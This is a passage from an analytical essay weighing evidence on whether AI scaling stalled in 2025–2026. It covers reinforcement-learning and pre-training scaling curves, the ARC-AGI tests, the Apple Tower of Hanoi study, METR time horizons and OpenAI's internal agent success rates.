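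The gains get more expensive. On many tests, multiplying the amount of reasoning by a fixed factor adds roughly the same number of points each time, until the score nears its maximum. At GPT-6 Astra's price of $50 per million tokens of output, a customer pays 5 cents per question for 1,000 tokens of reasoning, 50 cents for 10,000 and $5 for 100,000. If the first tenfold increase adds ten points for 45 cents more per question, the next ten points cost another $4.50 per question.

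Noam Brown, who worked on o1, said in 2024 that letting a poker program think for 20 seconds had helped as much as making the model 100,000 times larger and training it 100,000 times longer. But poker has fixed rules, so a program can work out where each move might lead. The ratio doesn't show how much a model would gain from reasoning longer about something like a marketing plan.

In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, the philosopher Toby Ord used OpenAI's published results to find that a gain which takes 100 times more compute when the model answers typically takes 10,000 times more compute in reinforcement learning. Such increases were feasible at first because developers were starting from very little. If reinforcement learning begins at a thousandth of the compute used for pre-training, a thousandfold increase makes the two equal, but the next hundredfold increase takes as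 much compute as 100 pre-training runs. Based on social media posts, Sutskever thought that by November 2025 companies were already using more compute for reinforcement learning than for pre-training.

Ord concluded that most further gains from this approach would require models to write far more reasoning, which would make them more expensive to use. So far that is only partly true, since Astra needed far fewer tokens than its predecessor on software engineering. Astra also came from a larger training run, so this result doesn't refute Ord, whose argument was about reinforcement learning alone. But it does show that a developer can avoid the cost he described by improving something else.

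### Does reasoning training have a ceiling?

Pre-training had published scaling laws from 2020, but nobody had a comparable formula for reinforcement learning until *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri and colleagues, 2025). Every 100 training steps, Khatri and colleagues gave a model 1,000 problems that it had not trained on and sampled 16 attempts at each. They plotted the share of right answers against compute and found that an S-curve fitted better than a power law:

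R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the success rate after compute C, and R₀ is the starting rate. A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute needed for half of the total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. Suppose a model starts at 20% with a ceiling of 70%, and B is 1. It reaches 45% at C_mid and about 65% with ten times as much compute. Another tenfold increase adds only about four points, bringing it to 69.5%.

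Scores can't pass 100%, so the important questions are whether the curve flattens well below that and whether a developer can raise the level at which it flattens. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since revised, reports that the study used more than 400,000 GPU hours and that model size made the most difference. With a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute, a larger model matched and then passed one with 8 billion parameters. Reasoning training can therefore reach a limit that better pre-training raises.

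*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared the S-curve with a simpler formula in which every tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points. Both fitted the measured results almost perfectly, because the flattening usually starts beyond the compute that most researchers can afford. In mathematics, predictions were reliable only up to about twice the compute already used, and they were less reliable in coding and planning. Forecasters therefore can't safely use such curves to predict the effect of 10,000 times more compute.

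Amodei described the simpler pattern in February 2026. He said in Patel's podcast *Dario Amodei* that Anthropic saw steady gains each time it multiplied training time, on a wide variety of tasks and not just mathematics contests. He compared this to early pre-training, when GPT-1 learned from a narrow collection of stories and did poorly on other text, but GPT-2 learned from a broad sample of the web and could handle many subjects. Amodei expects reinforcement learning to broaden in the same way as developers add more kinds of task. The analogy is plausible, but he gave no curves that outsiders could check. Developers also have to build most training tasks themselves, whereas web pages on every subject already existed in 2019. Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, mostly agrees and adds that skills learned on checkable tasks often carry over to other tasks but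 work less well there.

### Pre-training recovers

In the same interview, Amodei said that pre-training was still giving Anthropic gains. SemiAnalysis reported that Anthropic, xAI and especially Google had benefited from scaling up pre-training. It said that OpenAI had not, but had since fixed its problems. OpenAI gave the first detailed figures in November 2026.

*Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gives the pre-training loss of the company's models on a part of its own code that they had not trained on. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and below 0.8 for the newest models. The typical probability that a model gives to the correct next token thus rose from 37% to 40% and then to more than 45%. Pachocki reports that a model with a loss of about 0.76 began solving open problems in mathematics one after another. Microsoft then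 tested its own model, MAI-2, on the same code and reported a loss of 0.819.

The machine learning researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, thinks these figures confirm that pre-training never stopped working and merely attracted less attention than reasoning. This overstates how much pre-training improved models before 2026. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and that the steep improvement began with GPT-5.3. OpenAI's progress from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 came almost entirely from training after pre-training.

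GPT-4.5 is the exception, with a loss similar to that of GPT-5.5, a successful 2026 model. The training run that disappointed OpenAI in 2024 had therefore made the model much better at predicting code, as expected from the scaling laws. But GPT-4.5 lacked reasoning training and was too expensive to run for the ability it offered.

These figures have weaknesses. OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and it is unclear whether the chart corrects for this. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so the change could have hidden some progress during the flat years. The amount of test code is small, and Ord suspects the shape of the curve is partly an artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts it. Raschka would like to see the losses plotted against compute instead of dates. Without that, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI used as much compute as the scaling laws predict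 for these gains, used far more, or found better methods. Pachocki attributes the gains mainly to long-term research and investment in compute, and to a lesser extent to AI itself.

He also argues that smaller improvements in loss will bring larger gains in ability as models approach the unknown minimum. This may be true, but it makes loss hard to use as evidence against him, since he could interpret even a flattening curve as rapid progress. Mowshowitz notes that loss and mathematical ability might both have improved in 2026 only because everything was improving at once.

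Better training text can improve pre-training without greater scale. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on every combination of yearly public data sets and published model designs from 2019 to 2025. The newer data cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 12, and the newer designs cut it by a factor of 3.7. Their largest runs used 10^19 operations, a hundred-millionth of what GPT-5 would have needed to continue the old trend, so the ratio between the two gains may be different for leading models. If a similar ratio holds for those models, the supply of text matters less than forecasts of a shortage assumed, because choosing and cleaning text can partly replace finding more.

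### How far was it a wall?

Pre-training results improved a great deal after 2024, so the method had not reached a fundamental limit that year. Judging by GPT-4.5, the main problem was the amount of compute that larger models needed. A larger model predicted text better, but OpenAI could get more useful ability by using the same compute for reasoning. Data was a second problem, at least for coding. Pre-training at OpenAI did stall for a long time, but reasoning training kept the stall from slowing product improvements much.

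In a November 2025 interview, Ilya Sutskever divided recent history into an age of research from 2012 to 2020, an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025, and a new age of research "with big computers". He did not believe that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything. Days later he clarified that scaling would keep bringing improvements without stalling, but that "something important" would still be missing (The Decoder, *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary*, 2025).

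Sutskever thinks models lack the ability to generalise as people do. He compared them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and wins contests, but makes a worse programmer than a gifted student who practised for 100. This would explain how a model can excel on hard tests and then alternate between the same two mistakes when asked to fix a bug. It doesn't explain why larger and better pre-trained models began solving famous open problems a year later, which nobody could have drilled them to do. Sutskever had a commercial reason to favour research over scale, since his company had less compute than its rivals. His clarified view is consistent with the results of 2026, but it no longer predicts a stall.

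Marcus explains the continued progress differently. In a November 2026 interview described by the news site Infobae, he said that AI companies no longer just enlarge their models and have quietly surrounded them with conventional software since late 2023. Engineers call this software a harness. It passes information to the model, carries out the actions specified in the model's output and checks the results. Marcus regards this approach as a form of neurosymbolic AI, the combination of neural networks and explicit rules that he had long urged.

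There is good evidence that harnesses matter. In 2024 OpenAI trained a model to produce answers in an exact format, and it succeeded 93% of the time. It reached 100% only when engineers added a rule that made any other format impossible. In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published the code of its programming assistant, Claude Code. Researchers estimated that 98.4% of the more than 500,000 lines was infrastructure around a simple loop in which the model makes a request and the program carries it out. But that percentage is weak evidence of how much the infrastructure contributes to the assistant's ability. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, said that his team deletes instructions and code with each new model, and that most of what remains handles security, permissions and automatic checks.

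Marcus's account can't explain why models also improved greatly when the harness stayed the same, as they did on ARC-AGI-3 during 2026. The companies weren't hiding the practice either, since OpenAI had published an article about it in February. Marcus calls these additions patches and says the field must start from scratch, which is hard to reconcile with crediting them for its progress. His evidence against scaling is also incomplete. *Expensive new evidence that scaling is not all you need* cites disappointing results at Meta and xAI despite enormous spending. Those results show that money and chips are not enough, which few believers would dispute, but other companies were getting good results from the same approach.

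Many believers say that one form of scaling replaced another. Amodei, who holds a version of this view, has argued since 2017 that progress depends on compute, plenty of varied data, long training and a goal that a model can keep getting better at. Predicting text is one such goal and solving problems is another. This view explains the timing best, because o1 was already available when the plateau reports appeared, and it also fits the later recovery of pre-training.

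It doesn't explain why a replacement was ready just when OpenAI needed one. Nothing in the scaling laws of 2020 indicated that reasoning training would work, and researchers had to discover how to do it. If "scaling" means any method that improves with more compute, including methods nobody has invented yet, then no stall could be evidence against it. The claim is easier to test when forecasters name the method in advance, as Aschenbrenner did with reasoning.

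## 2025 to 2026: tests of what current methods are said to lack

Sutskever's view that "something important" will still be missing from larger models is one version of a common skeptical argument, which holds that people have abilities language models lack and that scaling will not supply them. This argument does not depend on text, chips or money running out. The four abilities critics most often name are learning from few examples, learning on the job, coping with unfamiliar problems, and understanding the physical world. Some of these critics have founded companies to build alternatives, and others have designed tests to show the gaps.

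### The four claimed gaps

François Chollet, a former Google engineer, defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system learns new skills. By that standard, a system with a thousand skills is not very intelligent if it needed millions of examples for each. *AI won’t achieve general intelligence through scaling*, a forum essay of November 2025, illustrates the point with AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that plays the strategy game StarCraft II. AlphaStar first imitated human games and then practised against itself for the equivalent of 60,000 years. A professional who played 16 hours a day from birth to age 35 would have practised for about 23 years, less than 1/2,500 of that time.

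This comparison overstates people's advantage, because they come to the game with brains shaped by evolution and childhood experience of the world. After slow learning during training, language models can also pick up some new tasks from a few examples in a prompt, as GPT-3 did.

A model's parameters normally stay fixed after training. The model can use anything in its current session, but a month of work does not change the network. Richard Sutton, whose *Bitter Lesson* believers often cite, considers this a basic flaw. In a September 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that LLMs learn to imitate what people write, while an intelligent agent learns from the consequences of its own actions for as long as it operates. He would build agents that learn this way. Reasoning training partly addresses his objection because models learn from the results of their own attempts, but that learning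 also stops before customers use the model.

Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain for clues about future AI, makes a related argument in *Foom & Doom* (2025). People can enter a field that has no textbooks and work it out over years, building each idea on the last. Byrnes doubts that LLMs can do this and expects AGI to come from a brain-like learning algorithm that nobody has found yet. He thinks building it would be dangerous, so he isn't urging anyone to do so.

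Gary Marcus thinks hybrid systems, in which a neural network recognises patterns and a symbolic program plans and reasons, would cope better with unfamiliar problems. Chollet also wants to combine the two, through program synthesis. His system would search for a short program that explains a few examples, and a neural network would suggest which programs to try first, because there are too many possible programs to try them all.

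Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, thinks current methods mainly lack a world model, an internal model of how things behave that lets an agent predict what its actions will do. His proposed design, JEPA, compresses what it observes into a summary and predicts how the summary will change, rather than predicting every word or pixel. To predict a video of a windy street, for example, it could follow the cars and ignore the movement of each leaf. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* reports that a robot using one version, V-JEPA 2, followed commands to move objects it had never seen before.

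LeCun's start-up, AMI Labs, raised about $1 billion in 2026 to develop world models. Ineffable Intelligence, founded by David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on the Go program AlphaGo, raised a similar amount to develop agents that learn by trial and reward. Chollet and the software entrepreneur Mike Knoop started Ndea in 2025 to work on program synthesis. Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence had raised about $3 billion by spring 2025 without describing its method. Established companies are also pursuing some of these ideas. Google DeepMind announced plans for large world models at the start of 2025, so even if LeCun is right about what current methods lack, his company could lose to one that sells LLMs.

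### Apple's puzzles

In June 2025, researchers at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025), one of the most widely discussed tests of reasoning models. They used four puzzles that they could make harder one step at a time. In one of these, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as a halfway stop. The player can move only one disk at a time and can never place a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks and 255 for eight. The same short procedure works for any number of disks, so someone who understands it should be able to solve larger stacks too.

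Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved Tower of Hanoi almost every time with five disks and almost never with eight or more. In River Crossing, where pairs of people must cross in a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom, it failed with three pairs, although the solution takes only 11 moves. Reasoning models solved somewhat harder puzzles than ordinary models did, but both scored zero once the puzzles became hard enough. As the puzzles approached that difficulty, the reasoning models wrote less reasoning, even though they were far from their length limit. Including the correct procedure in the prompt did not help.

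*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written largely by the model Claude Opus, objected that some of the puzzles were impossible. River Crossing has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three people, yet Shojaee and colleagues counted every attempt as a failure. This was a mistake, but it doesn't explain the failures with three pairs.

Lawsen also blamed the length of the answers. One model's output broke off with a note that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". But at about ten tokens per move, the solution for eight disks takes only about 2,550 tokens, and the limit was 64,000. Lawsen conceded that the failures began well before the limit and suggested that the models cut their answers short anyway. Early stopping can't be the whole explanation, because Shojaee and colleagues also recorded wrong moves. With 12 disks, Claude made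 its first mistake before move 50, although it had made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks.

Small errors explain more of the collapse in scores. A model that gets each token right 99.9% of the time will write a perfect 2,550-token answer only about 8% of the time. At 99.99%, it will succeed about 77% of the time. A small, steady error rate can therefore cause a sudden collapse in the score, as with the long sums discussed earlier.

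When Lawsen asked several models for a program that would print the Tower of Hanoi solution for 15 disks, they nearly always succeeded, though he ran only a few trials. The program is a standard textbook exercise, so the models may have memorized it. Still, the result suggests that they had trouble with carrying out a long procedure by hand, not with finding it.

In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus dismisses the replies to the Apple study as weak and says that the most popular one began as a joke. That reply's origin doesn't affect whether six pairs can cross the river. His claim that LLMs are no substitute for conventional algorithms is stronger, but it matters less for a model that can write and run conventional programs.

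### A hybrid robot against a learned one

Marcus considers a February 2026 study from Tufts University a vindication of the Apple paper. In *The Price Is Not Right*, Duggan, Lorang and colleagues (2026) had a simulated robot arm play the Tower of Hanoi with blocks. They compared a hybrid system with π0, a vision-language-action model that turns camera images and a written instruction directly into movements. The hybrid learned the rules of stacking from 50 demonstrations. A symbolic planner then worked out the sequence of moves, and small neural networks carried them out. The team trained π0 further on 300 demonstrations, half of them complete games.

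| | Hybrid | π0, told only to play the game | π0, given each step of the correct plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| One move | 99% | 87% | 60% |
| Three blocks | 95% | 34% | 0% |
| Four blocks (not in the training data) | 78% | 0% | 0% |

The hybrid also trained in 34 minutes instead of about 40 hours and used roughly an eightieth of the energy.

The three-block result is weak evidence about reasoning. That game takes seven moves, and a robot that succeeds at 87% of single moves would complete seven in a row about 38% of the time, close to the 34% that π0 achieved. Duggan and colleagues also attribute most of π0's failures to poor movements, such as missed grasps, rather than to moves in the wrong order. When they asked GPT-5 to plan the games from pictures, 84% of its plans were optimal.

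The four-block result supports Marcus better. Even with correct instructions for each step, π0 tended to repeat the opening of the three-block game and carry the first block to the wrong place. The hybrid adapted because its planner could apply the same rules to an extra block. But the test covered only one small model and one simulated task that suits a symbolic planner perfectly. Marcus himself notes that the hybrid was purpose-built, and that he wants a general system that can devise whatever method a task requires.

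### Chollet's puzzles and games

Chollet designed his ARC-AGI tests so that memorising would not help. In the first two versions, each task shows two to six pairs of small coloured grids, and the same rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) gives examples of these rules, such as making objects fall as if under gravity or removing everything except the largest shape. Every task has a different rule, and the ARC Prize Foundation keeps the tasks used for official scores private. People need no special knowledge to solve the tasks. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), at least two members of the public solved each task in ARC-AGI-2, the second version.

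ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the grids with simple games. The player has to find out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the score for each level is the human's number of actions divided by the model's, squared and capped at 100%. A model that takes 100 actions where a person takes 10 gets 1%, so trying actions at random scores almost nothing.

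| | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, standard set-up | ARC-AGI-3, adapted set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, May 2025 | 3% | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5, December 2025 | 37.6% | – | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, March 2026 | – | 0.37% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | over 90% | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | – | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | 95.8% | 70.3% | 100% |

The first score comes from Chollet and colleagues' paper introducing ARC-AGI-2, and the December figure comes from ARC Prize. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports similar progress in the foundation's contest for open-source programs that run offline, where the winning score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 24% in 2025 to 91% in 2026.

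The ARC-AGI-2 scores are weaker evidence of general ability than they look. Chollet believes that OpenAI spent tens of millions of dollars in 2025 on generating practice tasks from the public examples and training on them. He calls this "preemptive brute forcing" in an article that wjfox and funkervogt quote in *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) News and Discussions*. A private task is a poor test of general ability if a developer has already guessed its rule. Cognizant's own experiment shows how far specialisation can go. Its tiny model, with 75 million parameters and no training on general text, solved about 76% of the public evaluation tasks in the original ARC-AGI but only about 17% of those in ARC-AGI-2.

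GPT-5.6 Sol provided a more direct check. Alberto notes in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that the model scored above 90% on both grid tests but only 7.8% on the games, where he thinks people reliably score above 90%. Little of whatever it had learned from the grids carried over to exploring an unfamiliar game.

ARC Prize had examined 160 game runs by two slightly older models to identify their errors. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes a game in which Claude Opus 4.7 found that one control turned a bucket and another poured paint, but never combined them to copy the target picture. GPT-5.5 mistook an unfamiliar game for the arcade game Breakout and wasted its moves. Marcus and Chollet had long predicted this kind of error, in which a model falls back on something familiar from its training data.

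Within months, scores on ARC-AGI-3 were near the maximum. Alberto had noted in July that they would get there by the end of the year if the trend continued, and with the adapted set-up they did so in September. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra, with the adapted set-up, used about half as many actions per level as the median person who finished it. The foundation had expected people to keep needing fewer actions than models even after models could complete the games, and it acknowledged that this was wrong.

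The adapted set-up contains nothing about the games. It preserves the model's reasoning between moves and condenses long sessions, using features that OpenAI offers to all its developers. Chollet accepts general features of this kind but rejects software built for the test, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. Such software can make a big difference. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a known game with software written specially for it, and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

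Astra's methods are also awkward for both sides of the debate over hybrids. It invented a compact notation for each game, recording objects, rules and plans almost as a programmer would. In another experiment, where it could run code, it wrote its own maze solvers, search programs and planners. Marcus can say these are the symbolic tools he has always recommended. A believer can reply that nobody had to build them in, because a large neural network wrote them when it needed them. A network that writes its own tools is close to the general system that Marcus found missing from the Tufts study.

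### Easy questions, answered consistently

In *Humanity's First Exam*, published on 24 November 2026, Kelly and colleagues at Google collected 544 questions that people find easy, starting from questions that at least one model had answered wrongly. The five best of 18 models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. Their average fell to 86% when a model had to be right on every repeated try and every slightly altered version of a question.

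Most benchmarks report something like the first number, which Kelly and colleagues say measures a model's best performance but not its worst. The difference matters most in long tasks. If a single mistake ruins a 20-step job, a model that gets each step right 97% of the time will finish only about 54% of such jobs, unless it notices and corrects its mistakes.

Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with these questions than with text. This makes sense because thinking longer about a picture is of little use if the model has misread it. The 73% figure depends on the choice of questions, so it is not an estimate of how often models misread pictures in ordinary use.

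### Which gaps have closed?

The gap in handling unfamiliar problems has narrowed most. The forum essay of November 2025 claimed that no LLM had ever produced a correct new idea in any academic field. Williams recounts that a year later, a mathematician working with Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis. ARC-AGI-3 provides a different kind of useful evidence because its games require exploration as well as knowledge, though they have fixed rules and a definite goal. ARC Prize said at the launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI, so it was not changing its standard when it repeated this about Astra.

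Models can now also learn a small game from less experience than most people need, but only after an enormous amount of training. A believer can argue that the cost of this training is acceptable because a company pays it once and can then run millions of copies. That argument works where data is plentiful. The forum essay lists areas where data is scarce, including psychotherapy sessions, private negotiations and the use of obscure factory equipment. Success in a game doesn't show that a model could learn to do such work from a few cases.

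Current methods still fall short in the physical world. The perception errors in Kelly and colleagues' study and the missed grasps at Tufts both fit LeCun's diagnosis, although neither study tested his remedy. Transformer describes some alternatives to scaling as still largely theoretical. LeCun may have found a real weakness without having the best way to fix it.

Learning on the job has been tested least directly. ARC-AGI-3 provides indirect evidence, because in its standard set-up a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. GPT-6 Astra's much lower score in that set-up suggests that its notes were a poor substitute for memory even within a single game. A direct test would give a model the same job for three months and compare its work in the first and last weeks.

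## 2025 to 2026: how close current methods are to human-level knowledge work

Employers mostly want to know whether a model can finish a piece of work, whereas puzzles and games test particular abilities. METR, a nonprofit research group in Berkeley, measures the length of the tasks that models can complete, based on how long those tasks take people. That length has doubled every few months, which has made METR's chart the believers' best-known evidence. The strongest challenge to this evidence comes from records of AI use inside OpenAI and Google, where agents reliably finish only much shorter tasks.

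### How METR measures time horizons

A time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity as fast as they can. For each task, it takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. It then gives a model six attempts at every task, and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure. Finally, METR fits a curve:

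log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here t is the time a task takes people and p is the model's chance of completing it. More capable models have a higher α, and β sets how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the value of t at which p is 50%.

METR initially estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 succeeds 50% of the time on tasks that take people 4 hours 49 minutes, but 80% of the time only on tasks that take them 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. A curve through those two points implies success rates of 60% on tasks of about two and a half hours and 69% on tasks of a little over an hour.

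A time horizon measures tasks by how long they take people, and agents usually finish them several times faster. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and the chance of success can vary widely from one task to another. On tasks close to its horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

### From 30 seconds to 27 hours

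The figures below for GPT-3.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 come from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). The next four come from a January 2026 METR update. The last comes from METR's 20 November report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

| Model | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (2022) | 30 seconds | – |
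| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 3 hours 34 minutes | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 5 hours 20 minutes | 3 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Best public models (November 2026) | up to 27 hours | – |

The intervals are wide because METR has few long tasks and little data on how long people take to do them. In January it had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but had timed people on only five of them and estimated the times for the rest. By May the models it tested could do so many of the tasks that METR called any measurement above 16 hours unreliable. The November figure therefore comes from new, harder tasks.

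The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than their length. METR originally found that horizons had doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Its January update gave a doubling time of just over four months for models released since 2023, and Kinniment and colleagues now put it at 3.6 months. Nine days later, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied how METR handles uncertainty about how long tasks take humans. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. It remains untested whether METR's harder tasks went to faster people, which could also change the doubling time.

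### What the trend implies if it continues

The time needed to reach a longer horizon is the doubling time multiplied by log₂(target ÷ 27 hours). A working month of 167 hours is 2.6 doublings away, and a working year of 2,000 hours is 6.2. Counting from November 2026:

| 50% time horizon | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| A working month | 9 months (about September 2027) | 18 months (about June 2028) |
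| A working year | 22 months (about October 2028) | 43 months (mid-2030) |

An error in the starting point shifts the dates less than an error in the pace. If 27 hours is too high by a factor of 2.3, every date slips by 1.2 doublings, which is about four months at the faster pace and eight at the slower one. Requiring 80% success delays the dates more. If the ratio between the two horizons were the same as for Opus 4.5, each date would slip by about a year at the faster pace and two at the slower one.

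These dates mean something for AGI only if several other things are true:

- **Growth continues.** The curve could flatten instead, as an S-curve would.
- **Longer tasks keep getting harder at the same rate.** Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, show that they haven't always done so. Difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.
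- **Real work resembles the tasks.** METR's are self-contained and have clear instructions, and it compares the people it times to new hires. An established employee knows the project and its history, which probably matters more in a month-long job than in an afternoon's work.
- **Success half the time is useful.** It often is when someone can check the result cheaply, as with code that has good tests. It isn't when a mistake is costly and hard to spot.
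- **Other fields follow software.** METR has found similar growth elsewhere, but from very different starting levels.

Critics have focused most on the last three of these points. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, calls a 50% success rate a low bar and points out that a model with a 16-hour horizon for software may not be able to watch a new film and discuss its plot sensibly. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, notes that the tasks involve no other people or agents and rarely penalize mistakes. He concludes that the graph is almost worthless as evidence on whether AI will replace knowledge workers. That goes too far, because a rise from minutes to hours on the same kind of task is a real gain, and it held up in the reanalysis of the human times. But reanalyzing METR's data can't show how well its tasks represent ordinary jobs. That requires evidence from the jobs themselves.

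### Office tasks, freelance projects and programmers

Two tests from autumn 2025 used real professional work and gave almost opposite results. OpenAI's GDPval has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, including nursing, law and engineering. Experienced professionals based the tasks on their own work, such as a legal brief or a care plan. Other experts in the same occupation then compared the model's work with a professional's without knowing which was which. They rated the work of Claude Opus 4.1, the best model at launch, as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. OpenAI later reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 83% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026.

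The Remote Labor Index, from the company Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, collected 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay. The projects include video animation, architecture, game development and data analysis, and half took the freelancer more than 11 hours. Evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work in place of the freelancer's. In the first results, published in October 2025, only 2.5% of the best agent's projects were accepted. Many submissions were incomplete, poorly made or in files that would not open.

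GDPval and the Remote Labor Index came out within weeks of each other, so better models can't explain the gap between 47.6% on the first and 2.5% on the second. GDPval tasks come with clear instructions and all the necessary files, and they mostly require documents, which suits a language model. The Remote Labor Index uses longer freelance projects that often require a finished video or 3D model. GDPval is therefore better evidence about well-specified office tasks, and the Remote Labor Index is better evidence about whole freelance projects. However, the 2.5% score comes from agents that are now more than a year old, and GDPval scores rose by 35 points in about six months.

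Neither test measures how much AI helps someone who is already good at the job. METR measured this in a randomised trial published in July 2025. Sixteen experienced programmers listed 246 tasks from open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. The programmers took 19% longer on the tasks where AI was allowed. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still thought it had cut it by 20%.

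METR repeated the trial with newer tools from late 2025. Programmers from the first trial took about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits about 4% less, but both results were consistent with no effect. METR found the data hard to interpret because programmers held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, which probably hid some of the benefit, and because some ran several agents at once, which made it unclear how much time to count for each task. The first trial is no longer a good guide to whether AI speeds up programming, though it still gives reason to distrust people's estimates of how much AI helps them.

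### AI agents at OpenAI

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* gave much more direct evidence of what agents can do in demanding jobs. It estimates how often they completed the tasks that OpenAI's own researchers gave them, without human help:

| Human working time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success depended heavily on the kind of work. Agents completed 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% that involved launching them, and 25% that involved writing code to serve models to users. For broader categories, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* lists success rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

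OpenAI acknowledges that some of the improvement since March may come from changes in what researchers choose to delegate. Researchers still credit people with nearly all the main ideas behind the company's recent models. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), one exception was GPT-6.2 Astra, for which a pre-training researcher credited the programming agent Codex with key insights. Other researchers complained of sloppy output that needed close checking. Yet 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with the newest internal model to having both a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. The median researcher's agents cost $2,400 a day at list prices, so OpenAI is at least willing to use a lot of its own computing power on them.

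### Naam's argument about the real world

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the writer Ramez Naam uses the company data to challenge METR's chart. He calculates that agents can handle tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI with 80% success. The OpenAI figure already allows for vague instructions, impossible tasks and faulty tools.

Naam compares these figures with the same models' benchmark results. Epoch AI combines many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and a rise of about five points on it has accompanied each doubling of METR's 80% horizon. On that basis, the models' horizons should have been 33 times longer than Naam found for OpenAI and 41 times longer than he found for Google. He adds that OpenAI's real-world horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend implied, so the gap is widening.

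Believers can explain part of the 33-fold gap by how METR times people. METR's contractors are new to each project, while OpenAI's estimates are for work in a familiar setting. Naam reports that an expert may be up to ten times faster than METR's contractors, so a job that would take a contractor ten hours might count as a one-hour job at OpenAI. This difference doesn't explain why the gap would grow.

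The choice of 80% may explain that. METR's formula can turn OpenAI's success rates into rough time horizons, if tasks in the two ranges take about 2.8 and 5.7 hours:

| OpenAI's own tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% time horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 80% time horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

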